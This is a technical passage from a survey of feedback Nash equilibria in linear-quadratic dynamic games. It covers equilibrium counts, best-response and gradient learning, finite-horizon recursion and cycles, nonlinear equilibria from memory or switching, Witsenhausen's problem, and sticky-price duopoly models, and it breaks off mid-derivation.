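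When the weights differ, Cavalagli and colleagues show that the game still has at least one stable equilibrium, and that it can have more only if $|a|\ge\sqrt{\sigma_1}+\sqrt{\sigma_1-\sigma_2}$, where $\sigma_1$ is the larger weight. Meeting this condition does not guarantee extra equilibria. In the earlier *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar two-player linear-quadratic discrete-time dynamic games*, Nortmann, Monti and colleagues derived geometric conditions for zero, one, two or three equilibria.

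With $N$ players, the same quadratic gives each player two candidate gains once $c$ is fixed, so there are $2^N$ combinations. *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games* (Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam, 2024) proves that at most $2^N-1$ equilibria result. Engwerda had found the same maximum for continuous time, where the equations are quadratic in the unknowns instead of cubic.

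Cavalagli and colleagues use these combinations in an algorithm in their paper on $N$ players. Let $S$ be the sum of all gains, so that $c=a+S$. For each assignment of roots to players, the program writes every gain as a function of $S$, adds the gains up, and looks for a value of $S$ that equals their sum. Each assignment requires solving one equation in one unknown, however many players there are. If the solution is feasible, the program computes the gains from it and records an equilibrium. In the example above, the assignments with different roots give $S=-8/3$, and one assignment with equal roots gives $S=-2.596$.

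The number of equations doubles with each additional player, so the method suits games of moderate size. For continuous time, Engwerda's earlier *A numerical algorithm to find all feedback Nash equilibria* computes all solutions from the eigenvectors of one matrix, but that matrix also grows exponentially with the number of players. For two players in discrete time, *Nash equilibria in scalar discrete-time linear quadratic games* (Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses Gröbner bases, an algebraic technique for eliminating unknowns from polynomial equations.

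If all players have the same weight, only the number $p$ of players who use a given root matters. One solution then yields a whole family of equilibria, one for each way of choosing which $p$ players those are, and the program needs to examine only about $N/2$ cases. The maximum of $2^N-1$ occurs if

$$|a|\ge(N-1)\sqrt\sigma+\sqrt{\sigma+\tfrac1\gamma}\,.$$

This last result depends on an assumption about the number of roots, which Cavalagli and colleagues support numerically but have not proved. For seven players with unit weights and no discounting, the bound is 7.41. In experiments with seven players, Cavalagli and colleagues counted between 1 and 127 equilibria, with the most in games where the players' weights were similar.

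The counts exclude the unstable equilibria that discounting can allow. These cannot occur if at least one player's weight exceeds $(1-\gamma)^2/(4\gamma^2)$, which is only 0.003 at $\gamma=0.9$.

### Which equilibrium best replies reach

A natural way to look for an equilibrium is to let the players take turns, each replacing its gain with the best reply to the other's. In the game with $a=3$, write $\tilde a=3+k_2$ for the factor by which the state would change if player 1 did nothing. Player 1's best reply is then

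$$k_1=\frac{2-\tilde a^2-\sqrt{\tilde a^4+4}}{2\tilde a},$$

and player 2's has the same form.

Suppose player 2 starts with a gain of −1.2, close to the symmetric value of −1.298. Player 1 replies with −1.402, and player 2 moves to −1.188, then to −1.175 after another round. The gains keep moving apart until player 2 reaches −0.451 and player 1 reaches −2.215. If player 2 starts on the other side of −1.298, the final gains are swapped. Near the symmetric equilibrium, a player responds to a small reduction in the other's effort by increasing its own effort 1.06 times as much. The other player then cuts back further, so a deviation grows by about 12% per round. Near a lopsided equilibrium, deviations shrink by about 22% per round.

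If the players reply simultaneously instead of in turn, and begin with equal gains other than −1.298, they end up alternating between both using −2.215 and both using −0.451. Neither pair stabilises the state. The first overcorrects, so the state changes sign and grows in magnitude by 43% each period. Under the second, the state roughly doubles each period.

Cavalagli and colleagues prove that this happens in every symmetric two-player game with three equilibria. They show that the symmetric equilibrium is a saddle point of the best-response process, so the process generally moves away from it. (The printed theorem reverses the condition, but its proof gives this version.) They also computed equilibria for unequal weights, over a grid of games with $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ between 0.1 and 2, four discount factors and $a$ up to 5. The middle equilibrium always had the lowest total cost, and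 the best-response process again missed it, so the method is systematically biased against the equilibrium that is best for the players as a group. A researcher who runs it from many starting points will find both lopsided equilibria and may conclude that there are no others.

### Terminal costs select the equilibrium

A second method is to solve the finite-horizon game, which has a unique equilibrium under standard conditions, and let the horizon grow. With a single decision maker, this works for any terminal cost. Salizzoni and colleagues treat the backward recursion as a dynamical system whose map $f$ takes the value matrices at one date to those one date earlier. Assuming that each $Q^i$ is positive definite and that the stage equations have unique solutions, they prove that the fixed points of $f$ are exactly the stationary linear equilibria of the infinite-horizon game.

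So each of these equilibria is also the equilibrium of some finite-horizon game. If the terminal costs equal the value matrices $P^i$ of the desired equilibrium, the recursion stays at those matrices and the players use that equilibrium's gains at every date. But choosing such terminal costs requires knowing the equilibrium in advance. With other terminal costs, the outcome depends on which fixed points attract the recursion.

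In the game with $a=3$, the recursion with terminal cost $x^2$ for both players converged to the symmetric value, 3.209, because the terminal costs were exactly equal. If player 1's terminal cost is $1.01x^2$ instead, the values with ten decisions left are 3.30 and 3.12, still near the symmetric equilibrium. With forty left, they are 6.6 and 1.4. A 1% difference in a cost that the players bear forty periods later therefore determines which of them exerts most of the control today.

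Salizzoni and colleagues found the same pattern in a game with $a=5$ in which player 2's effort is penalized twice as heavily as player 1's. They ran the recursion from a grid of a million pairs of terminal costs, and it always converged. Two of the three equilibria were attracting, and the third was a saddle point.

In *On the linear-quadratic, closed-loop, no-memory Nash game*, Papavassilopoulos and Olsder (1984) described a class of games that have a solution over every finite horizon but can have none, one or many over the infinite horizon. They noted that the limit of the finite-horizon solutions need not be one of the infinite-horizon solutions.

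*On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* gives sufficient conditions for the recursion to converge from zero terminal cost. They require that the state would decay to zero without control and that the players' actions affect it only weakly relative to the weights in their costs. In one range of games that meets them, the norm of $A$ is at most 0.6 and the norms of the matrices $B^i$ add up to at most 0.06. In these games, each period added to the horizon cuts the bound on the error in the value matrices by 36%. The game with $a=3$ is far from meeting these conditions.

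Even under these conditions, the limit may be one equilibrium among many. The same paper contains a game with four players, three state variables and nonzero target values that satisfies all the conditions and has infinitely many stabilising equilibria in affine strategies. The bound of $2^N-1$ therefore does not hold for vector states. The recursion converges to one of these equilibria, and its convergence does not show whether others exist.

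Another example in the paper shows that a long horizon need not benefit anyone. Four players repeatedly solve finite-horizon games and apply only the first action. When three of them look five periods ahead and the fourth looks six, all four have lower costs than in the limiting equilibrium, and the fourth player's cost is 198 instead of 1,016. These short-sighted rules are affine, though they are not an equilibrium of the infinite game, so restricting the players to affine rules does not cause the limiting equilibrium's inefficiency in this case.

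### Cycles and failures to converge

The recursion can also cycle, returning to the same value matrices every $L$ steps instead of converging to a fixed point. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that such a cycle is an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. The players use the cycle's gains in order, one set per date, and then start again. Their strategies are linear in the state but depend on the date, even though the game's dynamics and costs do not.

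The proof uses the closure argument again. If a player's opponents use periodic gains, that player faces a single-player problem with periodic dynamics. Under the standard conditions, this problem has a unique periodic solution, which the cycle gives. According to the paper, no earlier work is known to have identified equilibria of this kind in games with constant matrices.

To see how often each behaviour occurs, they drew at least 10,000 random games, with random terminal costs, for each combination of state dimension and number of players. With one state variable, the recursion always converged to an equilibrium, but it converged in a smaller share of games as the dimension rose. Cycles were relatively common, and short ones were more frequent than long ones. Cycle length depended little on the dimension or the number of players. In another non-negligible share of games, the value matrices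 stayed bounded without approaching either a fixed point or a cycle.

These simulations cannot establish that exact cycles exist, because a very slow drift can look periodic for a long time. Proving that a given game has an exact cycle would require solving the equations for all $L$ steps together. Failure to converge does not mean that the game lacks an equilibrium. In one game with two state variables and three players, the gains oscillated throughout a horizon of 1,000 periods, but gradient descent found a stationary equilibrium near which the recursion was unstable.

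Cycles also pose a practical risk for a controller that re-solves a finite-horizon game at each date and applies the first action, because it may use the same member of the cycle each time. Applying the whole cycle in order stabilises the state, but repeating a single step may not. In one cycle of length five, repeating the gains from one step would make the state grow by a factor of 3.2 per period.

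### Learning within the linear class

Learning methods adjust the gains from experience or computed gradients, often without solving the Riccati equations. In policy-gradient methods, each player changes its gain slightly in the direction that lowers its own cost. Some variants work well in zero-sum games. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves convergence to the equilibrium from any stabilising start when one player acts as a leader and the other responds.

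Mazumdar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* that, for general costs, the gradient process stops only at Nash equilibria but may avoid them even when it starts nearby. They generated many games in which this happens and observed the players' gains settling into cycles, whose averages were not equilibria either.

The game with $a=3$ shows a milder form of the problem. At the symmetric equilibrium, a change in the opponent's gain affects the slope of a player's cost 1.06 times as much as an equal change in the player's own gain. If the two gains drift apart slightly, the gradients push them further apart. Simultaneous gradient descent with small, equal steps therefore moves away from the symmetric equilibrium, as best replies do. It can go to the lopsided equilibria instead, whereas in the 2019 counterexamples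 there may be no equilibrium that attracts it.

Later work obtained positive results by changing the game or assuming more about it. According to the literature review in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to suit the geometry of the problem, converges globally in general-sum LQ games with a finite horizon. The counterexamples concern infinite horizons, so they do not contradict this result. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses independent gradient descent in games where a single function approximately tracks changes in every player's cost. The players then have something close to a shared objective, which the lopsided example lacks.

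Recent convergence guarantees for general infinite-horizon games are mostly local. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) alternates between computing the players' values for given gains and improving the gains, and gives sufficient conditions for convergence from a start near an equilibrium. *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* (2026) extends policy iteration to systems with random jumps and proves that the error shrinks geometrically, assuming that the iteration starts at a suitable point and contracts from there. Tests of local convergence are also hard to apply beforehand. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* points out that an earlier set of these tests requires derivatives at the equilibrium the user is trying to find.

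Players may not need to know that they are in a game. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, each player sees only the common state and its own actions, and treats the other players' influence as part of the environment. Each player fits a single-player model by least squares, computes the best rule for that model, adds some random exploration, and repeats this over increasingly long periods. The model leaves out the other players, but its coefficients absorb their linear rules, so the computed rule is approximately a best reply to them. The players' rules converge with probability one to the equilibrium of the game with full information. If that equilibrium is sufficiently stable, the error falls roughly as $t^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as long.

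This theorem requires best replies to be globally stable, a condition that no game with several equilibria can meet. Simulations without this condition produced oscillations that did not die out. The theorem is therefore reassuring about games with a single, strongly attracting linear equilibrium, but it does not settle what the same players would learn in a game like the one with $a=3$.

### Easy and hard computations

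Checking a proposed linear equilibrium is easy in any dimension of practical interest. Given the gains, one tests whether the state is stable, solves a system of linear equations for each $P^i$, and compares each gain with the best-reply formula. With twelve state variables, each player's system has 78 unknowns, which a computer can solve for almost instantly. Under the standard conditions for the single-player problem, passing this check also means that no player can do better by switching to a nonlinear strategy.

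Finding one equilibrium is easy when the state is a single number, because the search reduces to one equation in one unknown. With a small vector state, one can often run the recursion, best replies or gradient descent from several starting points and check the results. But none of these methods is guaranteed to work in general, and Salizzoni and colleagues note that the known sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist cover only scalar games.

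Finding all linear equilibria is practical for scalar games with a moderate number of players but not, in general, for games with vector states. With two players and three state variables, the value matrices already have twelve unknown entries, linked by polynomial equations, and there is no known limit on the number of solutions that a program could use to decide when to stop searching. If the solutions form a continuum, no list of them can be complete. In games with vector states, "the linear equilibrium" usually means the one that the chosen algorithm and starting point produced.

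## Nonlinear equilibria from memory and from switching between linear equilibria

Two simple constructions produce nonlinear equilibria in LQ games. In one, a player remembers an earlier state and reacts to any departure from the path it expected. In the other, the players use one linear equilibrium when the state is positive and a different one when it is negative. Equilibria that use memory can shift costs substantially from one player to another, but a little random noise eliminates them. The switching equilibrium needs no memory and holds from every state, though in the example below it produces no outcome that the players couldn't get from a linear equilibrium.

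### A two-stage game with memory

A small game, made up for illustration, shows how memory works. Player 1 acts first and player 2 second:

$$x_1=x_0+u,\qquad x_2=x_1+v .$$

Player 1 minimizes $u^2+x_2^2$ and player 2 minimizes $v^2+x_2^2$. Once $x_1$ is fixed, player 2's best action is $v=-x_1/2$. Expecting this, player 1 chooses $u=-x_0/5$. These two strategies form the only feedback equilibrium. From $x_0=1$, the costs are 0.20 for player 1 and 0.32 for player 2.

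Now let player 2 remember $x_0$ and use the rule

$$v=-\tfrac12x_1+p(x_0)\,\big(x_1-m(x_0)\big),$$

where $m(x_0)$ is the value of $x_1$ that player 2 expects and $p$ is any function that stays above $-5/2$. If player 1 does what player 2 expects, the added term is zero and player 2 plays its best action. But the term changes what happens if player 1 deviates. Player 1's total cost is still a convex quadratic in $u$, so it is lowest where the derivative is zero. Requiring this to happen at $x_1=m$ gives

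$$(m-x_0)+\tfrac12m\left(\tfrac12+p\right)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m(x_0)=\frac{4x_0}{5+2p(x_0)} .$$

With this $m$, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy, whatever function $p$ is. If $p$ is constant, the strategies are linear in $x_0$ and $x_1$. If $p$ varies, they are not. For example, $p(x_0)=x_0^2/2$ gives player 1 the rule

$$u=-\frac{x_0(1+x_0^2)}{5+x_0^2}.$$

The value of $p$ affects both costs, shown here for $x_0=1$.

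| $p$ | $x_1$ | Cost of player 1 | Cost of player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.59 |

If $p$ is positive, player 2 does less than its share when player 1 leaves a larger state than expected, so player 1 has a stronger reason to reduce the state. Player 1 prefers the equilibrium with $p=0$, because player 2 then responds to any state as well as possible. A moderate $p$ corrects player 1's tendency to leave the work to player 2 and so brings the total close to 0.40, the lowest the players could reach together, but a large $p$ makes player 1 do too much.

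### Başar's counterexample

The game in Başar's *A Counterexample in Linear-Quadratic Games* (1974) is only slightly larger. Player 1 acts at both stages and player 2 only at the first:

$$x_1=x_0+u_0+v_0,\qquad x_2=x_1+u_1 .$$

Player 1 pays $x_2^2+u_1^2+u_0^2$, and player 2 pays $x_2^2+v_0^2+\beta u_1^2$ with $\beta\ge0$. Player 1 remembers $x_0$ when it chooses its last action. The family of solutions that Başar gives has the form

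$$u_1=-\tfrac12x_1+p\,(x_1^2-m^2),$$

where $m$ is again the $x_1$ that the players reach in equilibrium. The rule is nonlinear in the current state even if $p$ is constant.

Take $\beta=0$. Player 1's best first action is $u_0=-m/2$, since the added term vanishes on the path. Player 2 takes account of the way its action changes $u_1$ and chooses $v_0=-m/4-pm^2$. Inserting both into the dynamics gives

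$$p\,m^2+\tfrac74m-x_0=0 .$$

From $x_0=1$ the results are as follows.

| $p$ | $x_1$ | Player 2's action | Cost of player 1 | Cost of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | −0.143 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 0.454 | −0.319 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.241 | −0.639 | 0.043 | 0.423 |

Here the player with memory gains and the other loses. As $p$ grows, player 1's cost approaches zero, and player 2 alone moves the state almost to zero, at a cost near 1. The equilibrium with $p=0$ is the feedback equilibrium.

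Whether the nonlinear rule helps player 1 depends on the starting state. With $p=0.75$, player 1's cost falls to 0.17 when $x_0=1$. When $x_0=-1$, the same rule raises player 1's cost from 0.245 to 0.75 and player 2's from 0.10 to 0.50. The squared term acts in the same direction for positive and negative states, so it discourages player 2 from helping when the state is negative. Player 1 can avoid this by remembering the sign of $x_0$ and reversing the sign of $p$ when $x_0$ is negative. With a single constant $p$, the equation for $m$ also has no real solution from some starting states. For a real solution to exist for every $x_0$ between $-M$ and $M$, the absolute value of $p$ must not exceed $49/(64M)$.

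The construction works only when $\beta\ne1$. When $\beta=1$, both players care about the last action in the same way. Player 1 already chooses the best action on the path, so a small change in $u_1$ has no first-order effect on player 2's cost, and the added term creates no incentive. The game is then equivalent to a team problem, one of the two cases in which *Properties of Nash Solutions of a Two-Stage Nonzero-Sum Game* finds a unique pair of equilibrium costs.

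The 1974 paper concluded that multistage LQ games have uncountably many equilibria, linear and nonlinear, if at least one player has memory. Başar called this "a serious threat to the validity of the existing results".

The problem persists in continuous time. In Başar's example, the state follows $\dot x=u+v$ over one unit of time. Player 1 observes the state throughout, while player 2 commits to a constant action after seeing $x_0$. Suppose each player minimizes the square of the final state plus the integral of its own squared action. Player 1 can add $p$ times the gap between the current state and its expected path to its planned action. From $x_0=1$, raising $p$ from 0 to 1 lowers player 1's cost from 0.22 to 0.14 and raises player 2's from 0.22 to 0.29. Both rules are linear in the current and initial states, so memory can produce multiple equilibria even with linear strategies.

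### Why noise removes these equilibria

The reactions that support the memory equilibria are not optimal when a player has to carry them out. In the small game with $x_0=1$ and $p=1/2$, suppose player 1 deviates by playing $-1/5$. The state is then 0.8 instead of the expected 0.67. If player 2 follows its rule, player 1's cost is 0.26 instead of 0.22, so it does not gain by deviating. But player 2's cost is 0.329 if it follows the rule and would be 0.320 if it played $-x_1/2$. The rule is an equilibrium strategy only because, in equilibrium, the players never reach a state where following it is not optimal.

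Add noise, so that $x_1=x_0+u+w$, where $w$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Player 2's cost can be written as

$$v^2+(x_1+v)^2=2\left(v+\tfrac12x_1\right)^2+\tfrac12x_1^2 .$$

If player 1 aims at $m$, the extra term in player 2's rule now raises player 2's expected cost by $2p^2s^2$. With $p=1/2$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, the increase is only 0.00005, but player 2 can avoid it by dropping the term. So no nonzero $p$ gives an equilibrium when there is any noise, and player 1 returns to $u=-x_0/5$. This equilibrium stays the same as $s$ shrinks towards zero, but when the noise is exactly zero, all the other equilibria exist again.

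Başar published the general argument in 1976. If independent noise can move the state into any region at every date, Nash equilibrium strategies in a finite-horizon game depend only on the current state. Letting the noise shrink to zero then selects one of the many equilibria of the noiseless game. In LQ games with Gaussian noise, the strategies do not depend on the size of the noise. Başar compares this method with Reinhard Selten's from 1975, which uses small random mistakes by the players to exclude equilibria that rely on unreasonable behaviour off the equilibrium path.

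The noise must have full support, meaning that every region of the state space has positive probability. If the disturbance in the small game never exceeded 0.05, player 2 could respond optimally within 0.05 of $m$ and threaten a severe reaction outside that interval. Player 1 would still have to take the threat into account, and player 2 would never have to carry it out in equilibrium. Noise also does not turn every strategy into pure state feedback when some players know only $x_0$. The noisy LQ game then has a unique equilibrium, but the players who observe the state use both $x_t$ and $x_0$.

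Full-support noise is usually a reasonable modelling assumption, since few real systems follow their equations exactly. It supports the usual restriction to strategies that depend on the current state, but it does not by itself imply that those strategies are linear.

The effect that creates too many Nash equilibria is useful in a Stackelberg game, where a leader announces its strategy first and a follower responds. The current and previous states together reveal information about the follower's last action, so the leader can penalise the follower for departing from the action it wants. In the discrete-time LQ games that Başar considers, the leader can reach its lowest attainable cost with a rule that uses only these two states. This works because the leader can commit to the rule, which players in a feedback equilibrium cannot do.

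### Switching between two linear equilibria

A nonlinear equilibrium can also exist without memory and without threats that a player would regret carrying out. An example is the infinite-horizon game $x_{t+1}=3x_t+u_1+u_2$, which has two asymmetric linear equilibria. In each, the player who applies most of the control has a gain of −2.215 and a cost of $6.65\,x^2$, and the other player has a gain of −0.451 and a cost of $1.35\,x^2$.

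The formula that Cavalagli and colleagues give for the lopsided gains yields $-(4+\sqrt7)/3$ and $-(4-\sqrt7)/3$ here. The coefficients of the two costs are $4+\sqrt7$ and $4-\sqrt7$. Let player 1 do most of the work when the state is positive and player 2 when it is negative:

$$\phi_1(x)=-\tfrac13\left(4x+\sqrt7\,|x|\right),\qquad \phi_2(x)=-\tfrac13\left(4x-\sqrt7\,|x|\right).$$

Both rules have a kink at zero. Their sum is $-\tfrac83x$, so the state shrinks to a third of its size every period and keeps its sign. From each side the players simply follow one linear equilibrium, and their costs are

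$$V_1(x)=4x^2+\sqrt7\,x|x|,\qquad V_2(x)=4x^2-\sqrt7\,x|x| .$$

These rules are a feedback equilibrium if neither player can gain by deviating at any state. The obvious deviation is for player 1 to push a positive state below zero so that player 2 takes over most of the work.

Suppose $x>0$. Player 2's action alone would bring the state to $2.549\,x$. If player 1 chooses the next state $y$, its action is $y-2.549\,x$, and its total cost is

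$$x^2+(y-2.549\,x)^2+V_1(y).$$

For $y\ge0$, this is the same problem as in the linear equilibrium, so the best choice is $y=x/3$, at a cost of $6.65\,x^2$. For $y\le0$, the future cost is only $1.35\,y^2$, but it is already zero at $y=0$, and pushing the state further takes more effort. The best choice on this side is therefore $y=0$, at a cost of $x^2+(2.549\,x)^2=7.50\,x^2$. This is more than $6.65\,x^2$, so player 1 still chooses $y=x/3$.

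Player 2 has even less reason to cross zero. Player 1's action would bring the state to $0.785\,x$, and moving the state from there to zero would cost player 2 $1.62\,x^2$ instead of $1.35\,x^2$. Moving it past zero would require more effort and leave player 2 with the heavier burden. The same calculations apply for $x<0$ with the players exchanged.

The Bellman equation therefore holds for both players at every state. It also rules out deviations that last more than one period. Each period adds $x^2$ to the cost, so any plan with finite total cost must bring $x$, and with it $V_i(x)$, to zero. Summing the Bellman inequalities over all periods then shows that no such plan costs less than $V_i(x_0)$. The two kinked rules are thus a feedback equilibrium of an LQ game with unconstrained states and actions.

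The calculation extends to other scalar games. Write $P_i$ for the coefficient of player $i$'s value function in a linear equilibrium and $c$ for the factor by which the state changes each period. Without discounting, the best-reply formula gives $k_i=-P_ic$, and adding up the gains gives

$$a=c\Big(1+\sum_iP_i\Big).$$

If $a$ is positive, so is $c$, and the state never changes sign. The other players' actions alone would also keep the state on the same side of zero, since $a+\sum_{j\ne i}k_j=c(1+P_i)$. No player then gains by moving the state across zero, so the players can use any linear equilibrium when the state is positive and any other when it is negative.

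A two-player game has at most three linear equilibria. Using one for positive states and one for negative states gives nine combinations, six of which are nonlinear. A seven-player game with 127 linear equilibria has 16,002 nonlinear combinations. If $a$ is negative, the argument fails because the state changes sign every period, so the players would use a different equilibrium at the next date.

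The switch has to be at zero for a similar reason. Suppose the players in the game with $a=3$ switched roles at $x=1$ instead, with player 1 exerting most of the control effort only above that point. Just above 1, player 1's total cost would be about 6.1 with its gain of −2.215, but only about 4.8 if it stopped at 1 and let player 2 take over. This gain is therefore no longer a best reply, since it was optimal only if player 1 expected to keep exerting most of the effort afterwards.

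A calculation limited to linear strategies misses these equilibria, but the players lose little by ignoring them. From any given starting state, a kinked equilibrium has the same path and costs as one of the linear equilibria. If the initial state is equally likely to be $x$ or $-x$, the two players in the example each expect a cost of $4.00\,x^2$. Their expected costs are more equal than in either lopsided equilibrium, but both players would be better off in the symmetric one, where each has a cost of $3.21\,x^2$. Nonlinear equilibria can matter more when they change the path itself, and in the climate game of Jaakkola and Wagener the strategies can even be discontinuous.

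The infinite horizon is essential here, since a finite-horizon version with quadratic terminal costs has only its linear equilibrium. If the terminal costs were $V_1$ and $V_2$ instead, the last-stage conditions would be $u_i=-\tfrac12V_i'(y)$. Adding them gives $9y=3x$, so $y=x/3$ is again the only solution, and backward induction gives the kinked rules at every date. Over the infinite horizon, both players expect to keep using the kinked rules, so their future costs also have a kinked form and the rules persist.

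Noise affects this equilibrium differently from the ones based on memory. Each player's action is already optimal in every state, so a random disturbance never requires a player to carry out a threat against their own interest. But Gaussian noise can carry the state across zero from anywhere, so each player's expected future cost depends on the value function on both sides. At $x=0$, both players do nothing under the kinked rules. With the value functions above, player 1 would gain by pushing the state slightly below zero, which makes player 2 more likely to get the heavy role, and player 2 would gain by pushing it the other way. The kinked rules are therefore no longer an equilibrium. The disturbance matters less far from zero, and the noisy game might have a smoothed version of the same equilibrium (with discounting, to keep the total cost finite). Proving that it does would require solving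 for value functions that are no longer quadratic on each side.

### Different information: Witsenhausen's problem

In all these games, the players observe the same state. If they observe different things, nonlinear rules can be better than linear ones even when the players share one objective and each acts only once. The standard example is a 1968 problem by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, which Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* describes as a team of two agents.

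The first agent sees a Gaussian random number $x$ and chooses $u_0$. The second agent sees only $y=u_0+w$, where $w$ is Gaussian noise, and chooses $u_1$. Together they want to minimise the expected value of

$$k_0(u_0-x)^2+(u_1-u_0)^2 .$$

The first agent should stay near $x$, and the second should guess what the first one did. With a variance of 10 for $x$, a variance of 1 for the noise and $k_0=0.1$, the best linear rules have an expected cost of 0.900. If the first agent also adds 2 when $x$ is positive and subtracts 2 when it is negative, and the second responds optimally, the expected cost falls to 0.520. With a variance of 80 for $x$ and $k_0=0.01$, a similar change lowers it from 0.792 to 0.331. Better nonlinear rules exist. Witsenhausen proved that an optimum exists and is nonlinear, but in 2008 Başar noted that nobody had a closed-form expression for it.

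The nonlinear rule works because the first agent's action is also a signal. By keeping its actions away from zero, the agent makes positive and negative actions easier to tell apart despite the noise. A linear rule can separate them further only by scaling every action by the same factor.

Linear rules nevertheless pass the equilibrium test. If the first agent's rule is linear, $u_0$ and $y$ are jointly Gaussian and the second agent's best guess is linear in $y$. If the second agent uses $u_1=\lambda y$, the first agent's best action is

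$$u_0=\frac{k_0}{k_0+(1-\lambda)^2}\,x .$$

In the example with $k_0=0.1$, the best linear rules both have a gain of about 0.113, and each is the best reply to the other. However, changing both rules together cuts the cost by more than 40%.

Small changes to the problem can make the optimal rules linear. They are linear if the second agent has to estimate $x$ instead of $u_0$ and the first is penalized for the size of its action, in which case the cost function contains no product of the two actions. They are also linear in a zero-sum version, where the second agent still estimates $u_0$ but the first benefits from the second's errors. Başar points out that this conflict makes the problem easier to solve than the cooperative version.

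Differences in information alone do not cause the difficulty either. Basar and Ho (1974), in *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games*, studied two players who each receive a separate noisy measurement of an unknown number before acting. The players have different quadratic costs, and neither can influence what the other sees. The equilibrium is then unique and affine. Basar and Ho proved this by rescaling each player's cost and adding terms that the player cannot affect, which turned the game into a team problem with a known affine solution.

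With several stages, a later player's information usually depends on earlier actions. LQ games with Gaussian noise can still have a unique linear equilibrium if later players also receive the measurements that earlier players used. According to Başar, later players must not also receive the earlier actions. Those actions would be redundant information, like the remembered state in the 1974 example, and a player could use them to support many equilibria, whereas in a team they would make no difference.

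## A continuum of nonlinear equilibria in continuous time

In continuous time, the conditions for a feedback equilibrium of the pollution game have infinitely many nonlinear solutions. These differ from the linear equilibrium in the path of the pollution stock as well as in the countries' decision rules. Some lead to a smaller stock than the linear equilibrium does. If the countries are very patient, the best ones bring the stock close to the level the countries would choose together. Economists first found such solutions in a model of two competing firms.

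### Two firms and a slow price

Fershtman and Kamien (1987), in *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, studied two firms that sell the same good. Producing $q_i$ costs firm $i$ the amount $cq_i+\tfrac12q_i^2$. At these outputs buyers would eventually pay $a-q_1-q_2$, but the actual price $p$ moves towards that level only gradually:

$$\dot p=s\,(a-q_1-q_2-p).$$

The price is the state of this game, and $s$ measures how fast it adjusts. Fershtman and Kamien found that, as $s$ grows without limit, the steady state under open-loop strategies approaches the Cournot equilibrium, in which the firms choose their outputs once and at the same time. In the linear feedback equilibrium, the price stays below the Cournot price however fast it adjusts.

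The reason is that each firm's linear rule makes its output rise with the price. When one firm expands its output, the price falls and its rival produces less. This makes expansion more attractive than it would be if the rival's output were fixed, so both firms produce more. Heston and Hu (2025), in *Technical Note–Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, showed that the gap in the limit is an artefact of continuous time. In a discrete-time version that contains the original model as a special case, the feedback equilibrium does converge to Cournot as the friction disappears. Their correction applies to this limit, and the incentive to expand remains when the price adjusts at a finite speed.

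*Nonlinear strategies in dynamic duopolistic competition with sticky prices* (Mino and Tsutsui, 1990) studies the same game without assuming that strategies are linear. It finds a continuum of nonlinear equilibria in addition to the linear one. *Voluntary Export Restraints in a Trade Model with Sticky Price* (Lambertini and Palestini, 2017) gives formulas for the steady states. With $a=100$ and $c=0$, these formulas yield the following values as price adjustment becomes very fast.

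| Behaviour of the firms | Output of each | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the price as given | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Linear feedback equilibrium | 28.2 | 43.7 |
| Open-loop equilibrium, same as Cournot | 25 | 50 |
| Most collusive limit of the nonlinear equilibria | 20 | 60 |

A cartel would also choose an output of 20. The stable steady states of the nonlinear equilibria fill the range between 28.2 and 20, so the linear equilibrium is the most competitive. Impatience narrows this range. If the discount rate equals $s$, the range runs only from 29.8 to 27.3, well above the cartel's output.

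Valentini and Vitale report in *Uncertainty and Risk Aversion in a Dynamic Oligopoly with Sticky Prices* that Mino and Tsutsui obtained the higher prices in a version with a price ceiling, provided the ceiling was not too high. The ceiling limits the range of prices that the strategies must cover. Kańska and Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel (2022) note in *Dynamic Stackelberg duopoly with sticky prices and a myopic follower* that over the full range of prices even the linear equilibrium rule has two pieces, because output cannot be negative.

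*On a Nonlinear Feedback Strategy Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game* examines a two-player game in which the state does not appear in the payoffs. The linear feedback equilibrium coincides with Cournot, but a nonlinear equilibrium approximates collusion, so near-collusion does not depend on the linear equilibrium being unusually competitive.

Conclusions about policy can change with the equilibrium. Suppose one of the firms is foreign and promises to hold its exports at their current level. Earlier work with linear strategies found that the exporter gains from this promise, because the domestic firm then cuts its output and the price rises. Lambertini and Palestini show that this result holds if the firms start from any steady state more competitive than the open-loop one, which includes the linear steady state. If they start from one more collusive than the open-loop steady state, the domestic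 firm raises its output instead, and the exporter has no reason to make the promise. Fixing the exporter's output also eliminates the continuum of equilibria, because only the domestic firm still has a decision to make.

### From the HJB equation to an equation for the strategy

The method of Mino and Tsutsui carries over directly to the pollution game, now with $N$ countries. Each country's payoff per unit of time is $u_i-\tfrac12u_i^2-\tfrac12x^2$, the discount rate is $\rho$, and the stock follows

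$$\dot x=\sum_{i=1}^N u_i-\delta x .$$

We can set the other coefficients to one without loss of generality by choosing suitable units for time, emissions and money. In these units, a country would emit 1 if pollution did no harm.

Suppose that all the other countries use the same rule $\phi(x)$. A country's value function then satisfies

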